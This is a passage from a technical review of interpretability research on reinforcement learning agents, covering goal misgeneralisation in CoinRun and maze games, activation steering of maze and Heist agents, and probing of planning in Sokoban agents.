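The policy and value outputs may also depend on different information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the policy needs features for choosing actions while the value function needs features for predicting reward, and that the two can interfere in a shared network. When Garcin and colleagues gave each output its own network, the policy network specialised in information relevant to actions, while the value network specialised in information about value and how the game changes over time.

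Koch and colleagues found such a difference in CoinRun by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value was highest just before the wall, where the coin normally lies. An agent pursuing the states its value function rated highest should have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its policy is better described as moving right than as going to the wall. However, screens from beyond the wall never occur in training, so the lower values there may be partly arbitrary.

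Readers of attribution maps can easily overlook this difference. In a summary in the comments on the post, Rohin Shah writes that the tools showed both the policy and the value function attending more to the wall than to the coin, but the maps that jbkjr and Langosco describe are for the value function.

Attribution to the policy would bear more directly on what the agent pursues. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a sensible output to explain is a difference between two logits, such as

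z_right − z_left = log(p_right / p_left).

Positive attribution on an object then means that the object shifts the agent towards moving right rather than left. If the agent pursues coins, a coin on the right should receive positive attribution and a coin on the left negative attribution. If the agent runs right regardless of coins, they should receive little attribution on either side, and its preference for moving right should already be present when the layer under study is completely inactive. Attribution leaves out this baseline, so one would have to report it alongside the map.

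Even this map could mislead on ordinary levels. The coin and the wall appear together on the right, so training could make the agent's tendency to move right depend on the two in any proportion. A large positive attribution on the coin would therefore not show that the agent would go left to reach one. Testing that would take a coin on the left, which never occurs in ordinary play.

### Colour, shape and the choice of channel

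Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the maze agents chose colour over shape. They first found a flaw in the published test, in which the agent trains on a yellow line and then chooses between a yellow gem and a red line. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across, and in a sample of 100 levels this made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. When visible, either object was one to four coloured pixels. The agent's preference for the gem was therefore weaker evidence that it chose by colour than it had seemed.

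They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends. Its lines and gems had pure colours, meaning that each of the red, green and blue channels was either 0 or 255. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels.

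The researchers measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, while a random agent took about 96. Agents heading for one object stepped on another, invisible one about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

Most agents trained on the yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the test line green, many agents preferred the line. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. The table shows what each channel contains on a black background.

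| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem. The green line looks to it exactly like the goal it trained on. The reverse is true for an agent that relies on the red channel. In the first experiments, few agents preferred the red line, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed to background textures that favour some colours. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, these agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference.

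If the colour channel determines the choice, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, but the first preference explained only 56 per cent of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. In the green channel, the yellow gem and the green line are equally bright, so an agent looking only for brightness there would have no reason to prefer the line. The agents that chose the line had probably also learned something about its shape, or at least its number of bright pixels.

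Another result counts more directly against the simple account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. In that channel, a yellow line looks identical to the red one and a red gem does not, so the agents should have chosen the yellow line over the gem. They split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps training barely adjusted the agents' weights for green, so the green in the yellow line attracted some agents and repelled others by chance.

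The study supports part of the CoinRun researchers' explanation for their failed visualisations, that agents can identify objects through simple visual shortcuts. Agents with the same training can play equally well using different crude detectors, and which one they learn seems largely arbitrary. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested only behaviour, so the study does not show that crude detectors cause bad optimised images. They also acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general. One could test the shortcut explanation by optimising images for agents that clearly rely on the red channel and for others that rely on the green. If the explanation is right, the images should be full of the relevant colour and contain no clear line.

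The random seed also limits what one can conclude from studying a single agent. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both played highly competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Retraining the published CoinRun agent with another seed might likewise change which cues it uses. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from its training. It compares over 100 training procedures and tests each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

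### Signs of the wrong goal before the test levels

The CoinRun researchers had already reported most of the warning signs: the long wall that accompanies every coin, the false coin beside a wall, and the lack of coins in the left half of the screen. Because coins never appeared there, the agent had never had a reason to turn back for one. Given these signs, completing 99.5 per cent of levels was no evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, though they do not show that it was running to the end of the level.

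"Understanding RL Vision" blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws and to enemies, and could have blinded it to coins in the same way. A large drop in the agent's success would have shown that it relied on seeing coins. If its success had not dropped, the result would have been harder to interpret, because an agent that runs right until it sees a coin would reach the end of an ordinary level even if it couldn't see the coin.

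A more informative test would be to paste a coin to the left of the character on a few hundred recorded screens and compare the agent's probabilities of moving left and right with and without the coin. If the probability of moving left hardly changed, the agent would be unlikely to turn back for a coin in a real level. This test requires no new levels and no attribution, but someone first has to suspect that the coin's position matters.

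*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies and presents them as a way to detect a wrong goal in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner. Such a tree is simple enough to read, so one can check directly whether it ever uses the goal's position.

Training can also search for levels that expose the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent earns, and reports that this helps prevent goal misgeneralisation. An agent that only runs right has no regret on an ordinary CoinRun level but large regret on a level where it runs past the coin, so the method would favour levels where the agent misses the coin if the generator could produce them.

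## Maze and Heist agents, read and redirected through their channels

Koch and colleagues' maze agents tended to head for the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training, but many also went to cheese elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched the network of one of these agents for what drew it to the cheese. They plotted the raw activations of single channels on real mazes, rather than using optimised images or attribution maps, and picked out the channels that tracked the cheese's position. They then changed those channels and watched where the agent went.

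### When the agent chooses the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In its training levels, the cheese lay on a random free square within the 5 by 5 area at the top right. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner. In 5,239 new mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

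Three distances predicted, with 82.4 per cent accuracy, whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was farther from the corner, more steps from the decision square, or farther from that square in a straight line. Straight-line distance would have no effect if the agent's choice depended only on path length, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent is drawn to cheese that is visually close.

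The evidence for this last effect is thin. The two distances from the decision square are correlated at 0.886, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 networks whose training regions for the cheese differed in size. The weight on straight-line distance was zero for three of them and had the opposite sign for a fourth.

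### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers plotted each channel for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In channel 55, a spot of positive activation moved with the cheese. They found 11 such channels by eye.

Only the cheese moved between these pictures, so the walls and corridors could not explain the moving spot. Dataset examples from ordinary play can't separate an object from its surroundings this way. In CoinRun, for example, the coin always had a wall beside it.

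The researchers tested whether the agent uses the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze, the donor. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a donor with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while a donor with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in the donor's location. Across 200 mazes, donors with cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for donors with cheese in the same place.

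A second measurement included a control. It averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Donor has cheese in the same place | Donor has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small, probably because the right move from most squares is the same wherever the cheese is. For the random channels, it made no real difference where the donor's cheese was, so the 11 channels carry something about its position that the others mostly lack. But donors with cheese in the same place still caused 70 per cent as much change as donors with cheese anywhere, so the 11 channels must also carry much other information that affects the agent. Mini and colleagues found the result somewhat weaker than they expected, and suggest that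 they may have picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general.

### Redirecting the agent with one activation

The simplest edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers had tuned the value by hand on one maze.

They measured success with a normalised path probability. If the direct route to the target takes t steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the correct action at step i, then

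P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

P is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the route, so long routes do not score lower just for being long. For four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.324 and P is its fourth root, about 0.75.

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average probability of a correct step towards the target, taken over all target squares, was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Neither figure is a success rate. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would take ten correct steps in a row only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 per cent. The measure also doesn't count later arrivals, which may still happen when an agent hesitates or turns back.

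The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post about the same work, describes the single edit as reliable only for targets in the upper right. Real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit did, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese. Someone searching by eye for a bright spot on the cheese would miss a channel that encodes its position less obviously.

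Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. The channels could also be described as encoding where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there. The results of the edits fit this more modest description well. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it did so most when the position was far from its usual route. Editing channel 55 therefore seems to act like adding false cheese, without changing the agent's interest in cheese. *Searching for Goals*, which describes a similar attempt on a small agent in an open-ended toy environment, also reports limited control. That agent had goal-dependent reflexes that could be partly redirected, but no redirectable long-range reasoning towards a goal.

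### Subtracting the cheese

Another kind of edit changes the whole layer at once. Let A(cheese, s) be the layer's activations in a given maze when the agent is at square s, and A(none, s) the activations with the cheese removed. With the agent at its starting square s₀, the cheese vector is

v = A(cheese, s₀) − A(none, s₀).

In 100 mazes, subtracting v from the activations at every step greatly reduced the agent's probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. This usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

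At the starting square, this could hardly have turned out otherwise, because

A(cheese, s₀) − v = A(none, s₀).

Subtracting v gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from a maze without cheese. The experiment is informative only because the subtraction kept working after the agent moved, and sometimes in other mazes, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. So v depends mainly on where the cheese is and much less on the walls or the agent.

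The researchers made a second vector by altering a maze so that a path led to the extreme top right, then subtracting the network's activations on the original maze from those on the altered one. Adding this vector drew the agent further into the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not keep it out of the corner, so neither vector controls the strength of a goal in both directions. Perhaps adding the cheese vector had no such effect because the later layers already respond to real cheese about as strongly as they can.

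### Reading all the channels together

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the same family of maze agents with other tools. Looking at first-layer channels one at a time, they saw walls, paths and corners, but nothing that singled out the cheese or the mouse, which marks the agent's position. In a slightly later layer, some channels responded near the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese.

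They then treated the activations at each position as a point in a space with one dimension per channel, grouped nearby points, and gave each group a colour. In the first layer, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. The layer therefore did distinguish the cheese, but only through a combination of channels. Similarly, telling yellow cheese from brown floor on the screen requires comparing the three colour channels.

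This method failed in the layer that contains channel 55. One grouping algorithm put most positions into a single group and each of the others in its own group. A group containing one position in one maze has no obvious meaning. Mini and colleagues learned more about the same layer with a cruder method, moving the cheese and seeing what moved with it.

Trim and Grayston also drew saliency maps for a few mazes they had made by hand. The agent moved away from the cheese towards the top right, so they wondered whether it was going to the corner first and then to the cheese. When they started the agent in the corner, it moved down with about 51 per cent probability and towards the cheese with less than 10 per cent, which counts against the idea. They got their most convincing results without saliency maps. In one maze, the agent could go up or take a step left that led towards the corner. It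 went left with 96 per cent probability, so it had learned more than a preference for going up.

### Three keys and a gem

A more recent master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, applies the channel-reading approach to Heist, a Procgen game with several targets. The agent collects up to three keys and opens the matching locks, always in the order blue, green, red, and then reaches a gem. The network has five convolutional layers, modelled on the one in *Understanding RL Vision*, and was trained for about 800 million steps on unlimited random levels. It finished nearly every level, with an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. This small network had failed to learn the game when trained on the usual 200 to 500 fixed levels.

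The author had the agent walk the same route through a T-shaped maze and, at each step, recorded the network's activations with each of the four objects in turn at the end of one arm. No channel in the later layers seemed specific to one object. The same channels were active for all four, with a different average activation for each. During the walk, the activations for different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. The author concluded that the network tells the objects apart by the strength of activation in shared channels.

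The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agent made the same moves in all four versions. A channel that responded only to the agent's position would therefore have a correlation of 1. The evidence for coding by magnitude is the gap between the curves.

The thesis suggests that agents with several goals may represent them differently from agents with one, since the maze agent had channels for its cheese. But the two studies looked for different things. The cheese channels were identified by small bright spots, which averaging a channel over the whole screen would nearly erase. The maze agent also had only one kind of object to find. Its channel 55 might respond just as well to a key, and testing that would require putting one in the maze.

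### The same number added everywhere

If the agent distinguishes objects by activation strength, shifting all the activations might change which object it pursues. The test used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. Without intervention, it still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time, out of habit. The experiment then added the same number to every activation in a layer, trying a range of values.

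| Layer | Number added | Object the agent took first |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12.2% |

The agent could still find its way through the maze, though at the extremes it more often collected nothing. Changing one number gives surprisingly precise control, but the table shows the best values from a sweep, which nobody could have predicted. Steering to the red key takes a positive offset in conv2a but a negative one in conv4a. Steering to the gem worked best in the first layer, at 50 per cent, and hardly at all in conv4a, at 3 per cent.

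The proposed explanation for the switch from blue to green is that adding 4.8 to channel 18 of conv4a makes the start of a level resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The channel's activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to collect, and they return towards zero as it collects each object. Their average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one episode.

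This explains the green key but not the red one, because a negative offset should resemble an even earlier stage, when blue would still come first. The author is uncertain about this too. The offset also shifts every channel by the same amount, whereas in play the channels change by different amounts. A closer imitation would record how each channel changes when the agent picks up the blue key, then add those changes.

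### Clamping parts of the maze to zero

For a more direct test, the author set the activations in chosen regions of the map to zero, leaving the maze unchanged and the agent free to walk anywhere. When three arms of the cross-shaped maze were zeroed, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test. When the author shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whatever they contained. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough for this, and leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by as much as 25 per cent.

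The author counts this as the best causal evidence because zero is a normal value for these activations, while many of the other edits used values that rarely occur in play. It shows that the agent needs these channels' information about a region to go there, but not that the negative values in particular matter. Clamping removes everything the channels contain in that region, positive and negative, and an agent that could no longer detect the objects in three arms would also go to the fourth.

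If the network next applies a ReLU to these values, −12.6 and −0.8 both become zero, and clamping a negative value to zero has no effect on later layers. The redirection would then have to come from removing the positive values. Clamping only the negative values in one run and only the positive values in another would show whether it does.

Most of the results come from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The pattern of negative regions also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed, so the list of 13 channels is probably specific to the one studied most. The thesis includes no experiments on another game or a larger network.

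### What a top-activating image would show

Suppose a channel has an average activation of −12 when the blue key is next, −8 for the green key, −4 for the red and −1 for the gem. The screens with the highest activations all come from the end of a level. Someone who looked only at those would probably name the channel "gem" and miss that it distinguishes all four stages.

The patches with the highest activation would also mislead. If negative values mark places where something is left to collect, the highest values lie where nothing is left, so the patches would show empty corridors. Gradient-based feature visualisation has the same problem because it too finds only inputs that produce high activations. The Sokoban agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also has a channel that uses negative values, in this case to signal pushing a box down.

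Looking at the lowest activations as well would reveal the unfinished parts of the maze, but it would still miss the green and red keys, which have middling values. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about what happens between them, and this is a concrete case of that limit. Examples drawn from the whole range of activation would help. Swapping one object and leaving the rest of the screen unchanged, as in the T-shaped maze, would also help.

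### Why sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects

A channel that responds to four objects might be combining several separate features, a problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. The author trained five on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many features as the layer has channels and each processing one position of the map at a time. When their reconstructions replaced the layer's activations, the agent performed at 102 per cent of its original level for conv3a and 99.6 per cent for conv4a. But the new features behaved like the old channels, and none responded to only one object.

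If the network really does code objects by magnitude, this is what one should expect. Let d be a fixed pattern across the channels, and suppose that the activations at some position are kd, with k = 1 for the blue key, 2 for the green, 3 for the red and 4 for the gem. A typical sparse autoencoder computes each feature as

h = max(0, w · (kd) + b) = max(0, k(w · d) + b).

The expression inside the brackets is linear in k, so it can only rise or only fall as k increases, and no feature can be active for the green key but inactive for both the blue and the red. Training wouldn't favour such a feature anyway, because a single feature with strength k already reconstructs all four cases exactly while every other feature stays at zero.

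The high recovered performance is consistent with this explanation. It shows that the reconstruction kept what the agent needs, but an autoencoder that merely copied every channel would also score 100 per cent. If the penalty on active features was mild, the autoencoders may have copied the channels more or less unchanged, and that possibility weakens the author's conclusion that shared channels are a genuine property of the network. Five runs with the same result make bad luck unlikely, but a penalty that was too weak would have affected all of them.

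The author compared features and channels by setting one at a time to a chosen value at a single position, in a maze with the four objects in different arms. A single feature or channel could send the agent to different objects depending on its value. Most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activation, so the author treats these results as evidence about the structure of the weights, not about how the agent normally chooses.

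### What linear probes could read

Linear probes on conv3a and conv4a identified the agent's current target very well, although no channel or autoencoder feature in those layers seemed specific to one object.

| Layer | Direction to move | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 (dense) | 62.9% | 87.5% |
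| fc2 (dense) | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 (dense) | 21.1% | 20.4% |

Coding by magnitude allows this because a probe compares several scores. In the example with activations kd, let the probe give object j the score 2jk − j², which is a straight line in k. This score equals k² − (k − j)², so it is always highest for the right object, where j = k. For the green key, k = 2 and the four scores are 3, 4, 3 and 0.

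The author interprets the table as evidence of two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers work out how to reach it. The falling accuracy for the target fits this interpretation, but the accuracy for direction barely fits it, since it is already 63.6 per cent at conv3a and only 67.3 per cent at fc2.

The probe results for conv1a and fc3, at either end of the table, also look odd. Conv1a, unlike conv3a and conv4a, had channels that each specialised in one object: five identified the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. A probe on the whole layer could have relied on those channels and ignored the rest, so its score of 20 per cent suggests that it was poorly fitted, perhaps because it had so many activations to weigh. The author describes fc3 as the point where information is compressed into the action probabilities,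 so the direction of the next move ought to be easy to read there, but the probe did no better than chance. A simple check would be to fit a probe to the policy's own logits, from which a working probe should be able to predict the agent's next move.

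## Planning and memory, which no single image shows

An agent with memory can act on something that left the screen many steps ago, and an agent that plans may change its plan while the screen stays the same. In both cases the activations depend on more than the current observation, so no single image can fully explain them. *Understanding RL Vision* avoided the problem by using a CoinRun agent with no memory. Other researchers have addressed it by optimising whole sequences of play, or by guessing what a plan would contain and looking for that in the activations.

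### Memory inside and outside the network

Chiswick, Braun, Sharkey and colleagues list three obstacles to feature visualisation for agents in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a talk given by Sharkey. First, agents use memory to coordinate their actions over time. Second, they may also use the environment as a memory, and gradients cannot pass through an ordinary game program because it is not differentiable. Third, optimised inputs tend to be unrealistic, which destroys any information the agent had stored in the environment.

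An agent can store information in its activations or in its environment. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article on this approach, calls the second kind of storage external memory. Suppose an agent sees a red or green light at the start of a corridor and has to choose between two doors at the end. It could keep the colour in its activations, or it could walk along the left wall after a red light and the right wall after a green one, so that its position on the screen records the colour.

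The chain rule separates the two routes. Let h₁ and h₂ be the agent's memory at two successive steps, with

a₁ = π(h₁), x₂ = E(x₁, a₁) and h₂ = H(h₁, x₂),

where x is the screen, a the action and E the game. The effect of the earlier memory on the later one is then

dh₂/dh₁ = ∂H/∂h₁ + (∂H/∂x₂)(∂E/∂a₁)(∂π/∂h₁).

The first term is memory inside the network, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. The second is the influence that passes through the action into the next screen and back to the network. Computing it requires ∂E/∂a₁, which a game program does not provide. For the agent that walks along the wall, the first term could be zero and the second could account for everything it remembers.

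### Optimising whole sequences

The researchers solve this by replacing E with a neural network trained to simulate the game. The simulator is a variational autoencoder, like the single-frame generator for Atari, but its decoder produces a sequence of CoinRun screens. The trained agent sits inside the decoder with its weights fixed, and a recurrent network with 1,024 units learns how the game responds to the agent's actions. The researchers also ran the simulator with an untrained agent and with a program that always jumped right. The game's dynamics stayed roughly realistic, so the simulator had learned more than the trained agent's behaviour.

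Gradients can now pass through both the agent and the game, so the program can adjust the decoder's input until the sequence has a chosen property. The researchers optimised for sequences with a high or low value, sequences whose value rose or fell between the first and second halves, and sequences with a particular series of actions, such as moving backwards throughout. Optimising for a falling value is useful because it can reveal failures that the agent's earlier value estimates did not predict.

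The researchers also maximised single neurons in the agent's memory. Most of these neurons remained hard to interpret even though the sequences looked much like real play, so unrealistic inputs can't be the only reason feature visualisation does badly on agents. The sequences looked more meaningful when the researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and maximised those. The draft has only the placeholder "XYZ" where it should name what these directions represent.

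The simulator also makes it possible to trace saliency from an action back to earlier screens and memory states. In one example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the 20th step. The buzzsaw on screen just before the jump contributed to it, as did a direction in the memory that responds to buzzsaws. For longer behaviours, the researchers propose averaging the simulator's activations and the agent's action logits over many instances of the behaviour, then attributing a new sequence's similarity to this average.

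These maps, which the draft treats as evidence of causes, are at best evidence about causes in the simulator, and a gradient only describes the effect of a small change. The researchers therefore also edited the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the buzzsaw direction, they moved it in the direction for boxes instead, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This is the right kind of test, but without the planned statistics, readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether other swaps would have had it too. A second swap, between a plain chasm and a chasm with an island in it, also made the agent die more often. As described, though, it replaces the island direction with the plain chasm direction, which is the opposite of what would make an agent expect an island.

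The simulator had limits even in CoinRun. The researchers had to make the backgrounds black, and play sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. The agent always took its most probable action, so the simulations left out rarer behaviour. A simulated sequence can also contain events that the real game would not produce. Replaying the agent's actions in the real game from the same starting screen would expose such errors.

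The draft suggests that agents which learn a model of their environment could supply part of the simulator themselves. DreamerV3 (2023), for example, learns a recurrent model that predicts future observations and rewards, and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. Its memory and its simulator are therefore partly the same network. Sequences optimised inside the model would show what it predicts, including its mistakes. Researchers would still have to identify which activations carry a memory from one step to the next, and edit them to confirm it.

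### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, started from a guess about what a plan would look like. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through future moves. Yet agents with this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests they use the time to plan.

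The network, called a DRC, has three recurrent layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each action, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The memory carries over from tick to tick and from action to action.

A single optimised image is a poor tool for this network. While the agent stands still for five steps, the observation stays the same but the memory keeps changing over 15 ticks, so the same board can produce a strong activation at one tick and none at another. Even a good image would show only boxes, walls and targets. It might show where a channel tends to be active, but not that the activation stands for a push the agent will make ten moves later. Discovering that requires comparing the activations with what the agent then does.

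Bush and colleagues probed the agent's memory for two concepts. For each square, the first is the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The correct labels are known only when the episode ends. They trained linear probes on 3,000 recorded episodes to predict the labels from the memory, and tested the probes on another 1,000.

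Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. Each label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The table shows averages of their published per-label scores.

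| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| The square itself on the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory at that square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Memory at that square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory at that square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The surrounding 3 by 3 squares on the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory at those 3 by 3 squares, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

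The memory at a single square predicts the agent's future moves well, and adding its neighbours helps only a little, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at the matching position in its memory. The comparison with a probe on the board is weaker evidence than it looks, because one square of the board contains almost no information about where a box will go, while the memory at that square has received information from all over the board. A probe on an untrained copy of the network would have been a fairer baseline.

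### How the plan develops

When the researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its access to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided this. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary, describes the agent also forming coherent plans on boards with six boxes, and on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent itself.

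Bush and colleagues interpret the change of route as the agent evaluating a plan and rejecting it. The arrows show that the plan changed, but not why. To measure the change over many levels, they made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. The probe's predictions improved over the 15 ticks. But these predictions were scored against what the agent later did, so the score would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan.

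Tests on a special set of 200 levels give better evidence that the extra ticks improve the plan. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of the levels when it had to act at once, but solved the great majority after standing still for long enough.

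The researchers also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training. Probes could read the plan well in the same versions that benefited from extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plan, but the probes' accuracy and the benefit from extra time might both simply increase as the agent learns the game.

### Changing the plan

The researchers then edited the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. Each probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each label. To make the memory g at one square represent "push right", for example, the researchers added the corresponding weights:

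g′ = g + w_right.

They built levels with a short and a long solution, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe weights for "never" on the squares of the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added the weights of random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

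| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The high success rates for the agent's path are less clear evidence than they appear, because random probes sometimes worked too. In layer 3, five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. In some cases, disturbing the memory along the short path seems to be enough to send the agent the other way. The edits to the box's route in layer 3 are more convincing, because random probes almost never worked there. Leaving out the "never" part of the edit, which blocks the short route, also reduced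 success much less for the box's route than for the agent's path.

The best evidence of planning comes from the corridor levels. In one version of the edit, the researchers added only the weights for the agent stepping into the corridor later on and changed nothing about the box. In layer 2 this often made the agent move the box out of the way and solve a level it would otherwise have failed. Changing one part of the plan had changed another part that conflicted with it, which one would expect if the network checks whether its planned moves fit together. Adding the right direction for the box is a weaker test because it comes close to giving the agent the answer. That edit worked much better in layer 3, and in layer 2 it did no better than random weights. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

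This network suits the method unusually well because its memory is a grid, like the Sokoban board, and each move affects only neighbouring squares. The researchers also report evidence of planning in an agent without this kind of memory, and preliminary results in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

### From probes to weights

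*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how a plan of this kind develops. Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC network, trained on images of 10×10 boards. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and found that single channels contained the plan, so no probe was needed. For example, a channel for pushing boxes right is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box right. They labelled 59 channels as path channels: 20 for box movement, 10 for agent movement and 29 that combined several directions. Of the other 37, 16 held the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 had no clear meaning.

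To test these labels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored at the previous step and let the network recompute it from everything else. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

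They also compared editing channels with using probes to change the agent's action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases and a box probe in 82.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. For the agent's own movement, the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and the probe in only 20.7 per cent. The researchers explain that a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. Adding the probe's weights to the memory then changes those channels too.

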